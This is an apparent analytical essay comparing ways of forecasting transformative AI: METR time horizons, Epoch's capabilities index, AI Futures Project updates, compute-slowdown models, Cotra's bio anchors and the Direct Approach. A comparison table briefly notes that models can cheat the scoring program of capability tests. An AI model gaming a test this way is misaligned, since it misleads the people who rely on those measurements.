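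The effect of one index point on a score depends on the benchmark. If a benchmark's a is 0.1 and its difficulty is 140, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 27%, and GPT-5, which is 20 points higher on the index, would score 73%, a gain of 46 percentage points. Another 20 index points would add only 22 percentage points, bringing the score to 95%. This helps forecasting because the index can keep rising steadily while scores on any one benchmark level off.

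Difficulty estimates are less reliable for the hardest benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the data can't show whether a benchmark is very hard or just somewhat too hard for existing models. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks. If so, a forecaster who used their estimates would predict that AI will solve the benchmarks later than it actually will.

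Epoch AI's index covers coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and tasks in which a model acts on its own, a much broader range than METR's tasks. But forecasters can't tell from the index whether a system that scores 170 or 250 could run a laboratory. Nguyen and Fithian note that Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie the scale to an outside measure, but that this also makes the result harder to interpret. With METR's time horizon, forecasters can at least propose a threshold, since people have some idea of what a month of work involves.

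### How long a horizon is long enough?

The AI Futures Project has the best-known forecast based on such a threshold. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Until early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate was that reaching this milestone would require an 80% time horizon of three years. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he lowered that estimate to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

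His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update gives three other reasons: the forecasters had switched to METR's new task set, added recently tested models, and revised their estimates of the current doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimate fell from 5.5 months to four. The update doesn't separate the effects of these changes, but we can estimate the effects of the two largest numerical changes if we assume the doubling time stays constant.

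- Cutting the required horizon to a third removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. That is worth almost nine months at the old doubling time and about six at the new one.
- Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of roughly an hour is about 11 doublings short of a 2,000-hour work-year. Saving a month and a half on each doubling brings the date forward by about 16 months.

Together these come to about two years, more than the year and a half by which he moved his date. The AI Futures model is more complicated than this sum, so the estimates are only a guide to relative size. They suggest that the faster trend mattered more than the lower requirement. His colleague Eli Lifland's forecast supports this, since it moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 with a smaller change in the doubling time and no reported cut in his required horizon.

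By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were calling it a huge weakness that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

A long horizon might not be enough because METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, have clear instructions, and need no knowledge of a particular company or project. METR compares its human completion times to those of a new hire or freelancer, who would be slower than someone familiar with the work. METR also found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work was judged as a whole instead of by an automatic test. A system could therefore have a one-year horizon on tasks like METR's and still be unable to replace an engineer who has to find out what the customer wants.

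The horizon also varies between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and using a computer, often with less reliable data. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. For some tasks, human time may not be a useful measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time was only weakly related to AI success in understanding videos, and another group's similar result for a broad range of work tasks.

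The error could also be in the opposite direction. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked whether AI might speed up software development ten- or a hundredfold before a company could do without its engineers. Most of the economic effect would then come before that milestone and require a shorter horizon.

### Do later doublings take less time?

After choosing a threshold, a forecaster must still decide how the trend continues. METR fits an exponential, where each doubling takes the same amount of time. METR reports that this fit the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The AI Futures model also allows superexponential growth, where each doubling takes less time than the last. One argument for this is that a person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one.

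Suppose the 80% horizon is one hour, and the next doubling will take four months. If every later doubling also takes four months (exponential growth), the horizon reaches one work-year in 44 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (superexponential growth), the horizon reaches one work-year in 27 months and becomes infinite after 40. The choice of threshold matters much less in the superexponential forecast, where raising it from one work-year to three adds only two months, compared with six in the exponential forecast.

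These curves are hard to tell apart by measurement. After three doublings, the superexponential curve is only about five weeks ahead, while the uncertainty in a single horizon is often a factor of two in either direction, or four months of growth. Moss (2026) makes this criticism more generally in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, and argues that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. A statistician who works with METR agreed in the comments with his approach to the 80% figures. Errors in the 80% horizons are a particular problem for the AI Futures Project, which states its requirement as an 80% horizon. Lifland and colleagues accept that people strongly disagree about how superexponential the trend should be, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions.

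Their August update therefore adds two other measures, revenue and coding uplift. Uplift is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. Since an uplift of 1 means no benefit, the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus one. Going from 1.5 to 3 would count as two doublings, from 0.5 to 2. Uplift is closer to the milestone than a test score is, because it measures AI's effect on the work of the engineers it would replace. But a forecaster still has to decide what uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and companies may be reluctant to publish accurate figures.

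### Does the forecast still depend on compute?

Extending a trend against calendar time leaves compute out of the calculation, but the trend still depends on it. The horizon grew while companies were rapidly increasing their computing power, and a straight extrapolation assumes that whatever caused the growth will continue. The AI Futures model makes the dependence explicit. It is still a compute-based forecast, but it uses the required horizon, uplift or revenue to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, then predicts when that much will be available.

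Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, try to measure the connection. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve at a rate set by how much compute researchers have for experiments. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of the total, then in the long run:

$$\text{growth rate of horizon} = \gamma\,(1+r)\times\text{growth rate of compute}$$

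Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute grows by 1% and algorithms stay the same, and r is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency grows when compute for experiments grows by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for r at OpenAI. With those values, ten times as much training compute would lengthen the horizon 2.8-fold. If compute for experiments also grew tenfold, the resulting better algorithms would bring the total increase to nearly eightfold.

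This formula implies that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. The horizon would then take four years to go from 12 hours to a work-month, instead of the two it would take on METR's trend since 2019.

Whitfill and colleagues apply the formula to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028. A one-month 50% horizon then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The 80% version is delayed by seven years, because more of the growth it needs falls in the slow period. (The dates themselves are already out of date. They use the seven-month trend from before 2026, and Opus 4.6's 12 hours would put that trend at a work-month in early 2028. The relative slowdown doesn't depend on the starting point.)

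To test whether γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms and differ only in compute. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in the log of the horizon across about four orders of magnitude of compute. However, they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

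The largest models fell below the line. Whitfill and colleagues suspected this was because those models were trained on too little text for their size. They calculated each model's loss with the Chinchilla formula, then replaced its actual compute with the minimum needed to reach that loss. This raised the explained share to 95%. So even in a forecast of measured capability, compute adjusted for loss predicted the horizon better than raw compute did.

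Some flattening remained after the correction. If γ really does fall as compute grows, a slowdown delays a one-week horizon by seven years rather than two.

The most questionable assumption is that compute for experiments, not the number of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. Adding human researchers changes the result only slightly, and halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45%. But AI systems that do research could add labour much faster than hiring can. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimates Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that's right, the horizon could keep growing quickly even if compute grew more slowly, at least until experiments became the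 bottleneck.

In response, all the forecasters behind the November update predicted that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of this before 2029. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also objected that forecasters should have updated months before, because the AI companies had already been describing this pace.

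### Loss and direct measures compared

| | Loss | Time horizon | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Language models of any size | Tasks from about one second to 16 hours | Models with scores on enough shared benchmarks |
| Saturation | Differences become too small to measure near the irreducible loss | METR must add longer tasks | Epoch AI must add harder benchmarks |
| Gaming | Test text can leak into the training data | Companies can train on similar tasks, and models can cheat the scoring program | The same risks, spread over many benchmarks |
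| Relevance to work | Indirect | Fairly direct for well-specified software tasks | Depends on the benchmarks and has no unit of work |

Direct measures of capability include the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which pretraining loss misses, and this is a strong reason to prefer them for current systems. But including these gains also exposes the measures to a bias. Ord notes that a program can score every METR task and that reinforcement learning works best on tasks of that kind, so progress on them may be faster than on work that is hard to check. Redwood Research's estimate of a twentyfold longer horizon on easily checked software projects suggests that the difference can be large.

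A company can game a capability measure without meaning to. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A company that improved its models on those topics for commercial reasons would also have raised their measured time horizons. Loss on a large body of fresh text is harder to improve this way, because no small group of topics makes up much of the average.

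Another advantage of loss is that a developer can predict it from the training plan, whereas METR can measure a horizon only once the model exists. To predict a horizon in advance, a forecaster needs something like Whitfill and colleagues' γ, which is itself a bridging assumption.

Extending the time horizon to the task lengths that matter for transformative AI would take many person-years of expert work. With four human attempts per task, timing one month-long task takes 668 hours. Timing thirty such tasks, about as many as METR now has of eight hours or more, would take roughly ten person-years, even if every attempt succeeded. Thirty year-long tasks would take 120 person-years, and the AI systems they were meant to test would be out of date before the timing was finished.

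## How far do the forecast dates move when the assumption changes?

Cotra's subjective seconds, Barnett and Besiroglu's tokens and METR's hours of human work can all be converted into training compute, so we can compare the effect of each assumption in orders of magnitude. Converting those into years requires a growth rate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it actually grew 10.7-fold. Each order of magnitude takes 1.8 years at the expected rate and just under a year at the observed one.

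| Assumption | Range | Orders of magnitude | Years at 3.6x | Years at 10.7x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon length (Cotra) | 1 second to 1 year | 7.5 | 13 | 7 |
| FLOP per subjective second to run the model (Cotra) | 10^13 to 10^19 | 10.8 | 19 | 10 |
| Tokens a judge must need (Direct Approach) | 3,129 to 141,714 | 10.8 | 19 | 10 |
| Slowdown factor (Direct Approach) | 9.85 to 289 | 9.6 | 17 | 9 |
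| Chinchilla constants (Direct Approach) | Original or refitted | 2.6 | 5 | 3 |
| Requirement for full automation (GATE) | 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| Required time horizon | 1 work-month to 3 work-years | 3.5 | 6 | 3 |

(The last row uses Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times longer.)

The ranges aren't strictly comparable. Those for tokens and slowdown run from the 15th to the 85th percentile of Epoch AI's staff poll. Cotra's cover everything she found plausible, and GATE's is the range users can select in the model. Epoch AI also shrinks its requirements towards 10^25 FLOP before calculating dates, which cuts the token range to 7.7 orders of magnitude, or about 14 and seven years.

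The growth rates are uncertain too. The essay uses 3.6 both for the growth in effective compute that forecasters expected and for the growth in physical compute that Epoch AI measured, so one of these may be a mistake. John Crox (2025) reran Davidson's model with newer data in *Takeoff speeds update*. He puts growth at about 2.5-fold a year in the original model and 12-fold a year in the measured data. The horizon range moves the forecast date by 19 years at the lower rate and seven years at the higher one.

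### Why constant growth is a simplification

If the requirement were 12 orders of magnitude above the compute of the largest training run of 2020, and training compute grew at a constant 3.6-fold a year, developers would reach it in early 2042. Cotra's central requirements were similar, but her median date was about 2050, partly because her model assumes that spending growth and hardware improvement slow down.

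Actual growth may slow too. Crox thinks physical compute can keep growing four- or fivefold a year only until around 2030. After that, each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training and about as much again to serve customers. He expects energy to become a serious constraint at around 10^29 physical FLOP, data supply at 10^30, and communication within data centres at 10^31.

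A slowdown in compute growth would widen the gap between the forecast dates for short and long horizons. If effective compute was 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms at the start of 2026, and it grows 10.7-fold a year until 2030 and 3.6-fold a year afterwards, it would pass Cotra's requirement for a one-second horizon in late 2027 and her requirement for a one-year horizon eleven and a half years later, in 2039. If growth stayed constant, the gap would be seven years.

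AI that speeds up research has the opposite effect, as in Davidson's model. So the table may overstate the shift for requirements that partly capable systems help developers reach, and understate it for requirements that developers reach only after money or energy runs short.

### The dates that the models give

The earliest compute-based forecasts assumed that human-level AI would arrive when computers could do as many operations per second as a brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used this assumption to predict a date of 2010, and in 1999 he changed it to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method around 2000 and predicted the late 2020s.

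We can see how other people's inputs change the date in this report's two main models. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, and 89 experts, many of them specialists in AI or catastrophic risk. Some questions covered spending on training runs, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. Rose Hadshar and the institute later put the answers into both Cotra's model and the Direct Approach.

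| Model | Inputs | Median date | Probability by 2050 | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Cotra's | About 2050 | 46% | Not given here |
| Biological anchors | Superforecasters' | Between 2070 and 2100 | Below 35% | 60% |
| Direct Approach | Epoch AI's defaults in 2023 | 2036 | 70% | 80% |
| Direct Approach | Experts' | 2052 | 49% | 74% |
| Direct Approach | Superforecasters' | 2065 | 38% | 66% |
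| Direct Approach | Epoch AI's later defaults | 2029 | 85% | 91% |

None of the reruns changed the number of tokens, the slowdown factor or the biological anchors. In the Direct Approach, the superforecasters' median is 29 years later than Epoch AI's only because they disagreed about spending and algorithms. The biggest factor was spending growth, which the superforecasters put at 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI's range at the time was 34% to 91%.

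The superforecasters underestimated spending, at least at first. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch AI estimated that cost at about $60 million for 2023.

In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its range for spending growth to between 146% and 246% a year because it switched from the trend for the largest training runs to the trend for all significant ones. It also updated its estimate of algorithmic progress. These two changes probably explain most of the forecast's move from 2036 to 2029, though Epoch AI made other adjustments that year. The later version gave a 10% probability of transformative AI arriving by the end of 2025, but it did not arrive.

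The forecasters thought transformative AI was much less likely than the Direct Approach implies when it uses their own inputs. With those inputs, it gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 for superforecasters and 65% for experts. When the institute asked them directly, their median answers were 3.75% and 16%. The question defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The forecasters must have doubted something other than the growth inputs. They may have thought the compute requirement was too low, or that AI able to do the work would not make the economy grow that fast.

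### What made Cotra's date so late?

Alexander attributes Cotra's late date mostly to her assumption that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the true figure was about 200%. By his figures, this underestimate accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall in her growth forecast, measured in orders of magnitude, and physical compute accounts for the rest.

An error of this size in the growth rate moves the forecast date by about ten years. Crossing 12 orders of magnitude takes almost 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. The choice of horizon length moves the date by about as much, because the horizon lengths span 7.5 orders of magnitude, well over half of the 12. Alexander argues, however, that the differences between them are negligible on that scale.

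He supports his account with Crox's rerun, which he describes as Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox made two changes. He raised the growth rate, and he also cut the compute requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. He reports the result of each change:

| | Requirement of 10^36 FLOP | Requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original growth, about 2.5x a year | 2040 | 2032 |
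| Updated growth, about 12x a year | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

Faster growth alone moves the date by about five years, and the lower requirement alone moves it by eight. The 2030 date that Alexander quotes, which neither change produces on its own, is the average of Crox's scenarios. Those scenarios range from 2026 to 2035, and all of them include a lower requirement than Davidson's.

In Davidson's model, algorithms also account for less of the shortfall in growth, because about half of it comes from physical compute. The original settings that Crox lists make physical compute grow about 1.9-fold a year, while Epoch AI measured four- to fivefold growth.

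The simple conversion from orders of magnitude to years matches the model better at the original growth rate than at the updated one. Crox lowered the requirement by 3.7 orders of magnitude. At the original rate, this should bring the date forward by about nine years, and the model gives eight. At the updated rate, it should bring the date forward by only three and a half years, but the model gives six. This is probably because Davidson's model caps the share of the world's chips that developers can use for training. Faster growth reaches the cap sooner, so the last few orders of magnitude take longer than a constant rate implies.

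Crox derived the lower requirement from the AI systems of late 2024. He judged that they could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and estimated that their developers had used about 10^27 effective FLOP to train them. In Davidson's model, automating all tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP than automating 1% of them. Starting from 2.5% leaves about 5.3 orders of magnitude, which gives a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

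The figure of 2.5% is a judgement. Crox points to interviews with AI researchers and to METR's tests of research engineering, in which the best systems of 2024 matched people who worked for about four hours, but he says the percentage is hard to ground empirically. With Davidson's spacing, changing it from 1% to 10% lowers the requirement by about 1.5 orders of magnitude. The size of the gap between 1% and 100% matters more. In Crox's scenarios it ranges from 4.5 to eight orders of magnitude, a difference of about three and a half years at the observed rate.

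*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* goes further than Crox and argues that estimating the requirement was the hard part of Cotra's task, and that she got it seriously wrong. We can't yet confirm this because transformative AI hasn't arrived, so Alexander and his critic both compare Cotra's forecast with what people now expect.

### Why an arrival date cannot settle the argument

Even the arrival of transformative AI would not show which number was wrong. A developer succeeds when physical compute P multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A reaches the requirement R. We can rewrite this as:

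$$P(t) \geq \frac{R}{A(t)}$$

The date depends only on the ratio of the compute requirement, R, to algorithmic efficiency, A. If both are 100 times higher than we thought, the system arrives in the same year.

Suppose developers train the first transformative system in 2030 with 10^29 physical FLOP. This outcome would be consistent with very different estimates of the compute required with 2020 algorithms, depending on how fast algorithms improved. If they improved threefold a year since 2020, the multiplier is 3^10, or about 59,000, and the requirement was 6 × 10^33 FLOP, close to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. If they improved 1.3-fold a year, the multiplier is only 14 and the requirement was 1.4 × 10^30 FLOP, which is below her short-horizon anchor.

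The same problem affects Crox's lower requirement. He calculated the effective compute of 2024 systems by assuming that algorithms had improved threefold a year since 2022. If they had improved more slowly, both the effective compute of those systems and the requirement he inferred from it would be lower, but the gap between them would still be 5.3 orders of magnitude. He estimated that gap, so comparing his requirement with Cotra's also requires agreeing on how fast algorithms improved.

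A forecaster who gets today's ratio right can still get the date wrong, because the date also depends on how fast A grows from now on.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance and working out how much less compute newer methods need to reach it. Cotra relied mainly on work by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. The newest needed about 44 times less compute to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 model, so the compute needed halved about every 16 months.

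Cotra assumed that the compute needed to train a transformative model would fall more slowly than it has for narrow benchmarks. Researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody can yet train a transformative model and see whether a change reduces the compute it needs. Reducing that compute might also require advances in several areas at once, such as vision, language and movement. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her model.

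Alexander thinks the choice of benchmark misled Cotra. He cites later research in which the apparent speed of progress differed by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, researchers had already found most of the easy improvements at AlexNet's level of accuracy, so progress there was slower than at the frontier.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Orders of magnitude gained in ten years |
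|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 1.2x to 1.6x | 0.9 to 2.0 |
| Cotra, according to Alexander | 1.3x | 1.1 |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.7x | 2.3 |
| Epoch AI, computer vision (80% interval) | 1.8x to 6.0x | 2.4 to 7.8 |
| Epoch AI, language models | About 3x | 4.8 |
| Crox's possible rate for reasoning models | 10x | 10 |

Over ten years, Cotra's rate and Epoch AI's rate for language models differ by 3.6 orders of magnitude. Crox's tenfold rate only illustrates what might happen if reinforcement learning greatly sped up progress. The threefold rate is also uncertain because, as Crox notes, Epoch AI had few data points, combined results from different tests, and couldn't separate better algorithms from better training data.

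### Does efficiency at a fixed loss carry over to capability?

These measurements often use loss as the measure of a language model's performance. The forecaster then assumes that if reaching the same loss takes a third of the compute, building a transformative system also takes a third of the compute.

*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* argues that this greatly overstates progress over several years, because most improvements in algorithms apply only to the models and tasks of their time and become irrelevant a few years later. Nesov compares it to claiming that a farm grows a thousand times as much fruit after its apple harvest increases tenfold one year, its orange harvest the next and its pear harvest the year after.

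In the extreme case, every algorithmic improvement would stop being useful after three years. At threefold a year, the total benefit from algorithms would then stay at 27-fold, and effective compute would grow only as fast as physical compute, which is 3.6-fold a year on Epoch AI's figures. Cotra's horizon range would again correspond to 13 years of growth instead of seven. Nesov doesn't claim that every improvement expires.

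The value of an improvement can also change with scale. Suppose a new architecture is no better than the old one at today's compute, but its reducible loss falls in proportion to C^−0.20 instead of C^−0.18. Reaching a loss that would have taken 100 times today's compute then takes about 1.6 times less compute, and reaching one that would have taken 10 billion times today's compute takes ten times less. A measurement at today's scale would miss this gain. Crox raises a similar possibility, that algorithms might act more like an exponent on compute than a multiplier. Conversely, if a method helps small models but not large ones, measurements on small models would overstate its value at larger scales.

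Measurements at a fixed loss also leave out methods that improve capability without improving prediction. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques reduce the pretraining compute needed by about a factor of ten, but a comparison of pretraining losses would not show this saving. A rate measured from loss could therefore be too low for tasks that suit reinforcement learning. It could also be too high for tasks that depend on skills the average loss doesn't reflect.

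Epoch AI's Direct Approach accounts for this with a multiplier for how well progress in computer vision carries over to potentially transformative models. Epoch took the values from an internal poll, and the median in its published specification is about 0.66. If vision models improve by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (2.5-fold), transformative models would improve by about 0.27 (1.8-fold). The multiplier is a reasonable way to include the uncertainty, but its value is no better supported by evidence than the slowdown factor.

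### What follows from transformative AI not having arrived?

Any wide distribution of compute requirements assigns some probability to amounts that developers have already used. Since none of those training runs produced transformative AI, the forecaster has to remove that probability. The method they use strongly affects forecasts for the next few years.

Cotra removed all probability below 10^23 FLOP, the training compute of AlphaStar. She also reduced the probability between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, by less at higher requirements, and left the rest unchanged. She reasoned that AlphaStar cost only about $1 million to train, so if a somewhat larger run could have produced something as valuable as transformative AI, some company would probably have paid for it. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and less than 5% of the others'.

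Barnett and Besiroglu also objected to cutting the distribution off at the largest run and leaving everything above it unchanged. If 10^25 FLOP wasn't enough, most people would also become less confident in 2 × 10^25. They admit that they know of no principled way to make this adjustment, so they treat the arrival of transformative AI as a random event that becomes more likely as training runs grow. If the requirement is R, the expected number of arrivals per year at compute C is (C/R)^0.3. A possible requirement R then keeps this share of its original weight:

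$$w(R) = \exp\left(-\sum_i t_i \left(\frac{C_i}{R}\right)^{0.3}\right)$$

Here C_i is a level of training compute that developers have reached and t_i is the number of years they spent at that level. Epoch AI's interactive model uses eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two at 10^23 and one at 10^25. The table compares the resulting weights with Cotra's before each distribution is rescaled to sum to one.

| Possible requirement in FLOP | Weight kept by Cotra | Weight kept by Epoch AI |
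|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0% | 0.2% |
| 10^25 | 50% | 22% |
| 10^27 | 100% | 68% |
| 10^29 | 100% | 91% |
| 10^31 | 100% | 98% |

(Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms and Epoch AI's assume 2023 ones, so the rows don't match exactly.)

Unlike Cotra's rule, Epoch AI's also accounts for time. If developers spent ten years at 10^25 FLOP without success, a requirement of 10^27 would keep only 7% of its weight instead of 68%. This makes sense if researchers need time to work out how to use their computers. Epoch AI chose the exponent of 0.3 to control how gradually the adjustment fades, and the value has no empirical basis.

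Suppose a forecaster spreads their probability evenly across the orders of magnitude between 10^25 and 10^35 FLOP, and a run of 10^27 FLOP has just failed to produce transformative AI. If they cut off everything below 10^27 and keep the rest even, the next order of magnitude has a 12.5% chance of containing the requirement. If they instead raise the probability gradually over the next four orders of magnitude, similar to Cotra's approach, that chance is only 2%. At the observed growth rate, developers cross that order of magnitude in about a year, so the choice changes the probability for the next year sixfold. The median moves only from 10^31 to 10^32 FLOP, or by about one year.

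The probability given to very high compute requirements also affects the forecast date. Cotra gave a 10% chance that the requirement was higher than her evolution anchor, and assumed that in that case transformative AI would not arrive this century. Without that 10%, her 46% chance by 2050 would be 51%.

Repeating Cotra's adjustment in 2026 would rule out much more, but how much depends on how fast algorithms have improved. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since 2020, the largest runs have reached about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. Her cutoff would then remove all the weight at the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 FLOP and half the weight at the short-horizon median of 10^31. If algorithms improved only 1.3-fold a year, the same runs would equal about 10^27 FLOP, and the cutoff would remove three quarters of the weight at the lifetime anchor's median and none at the short-horizon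 median.
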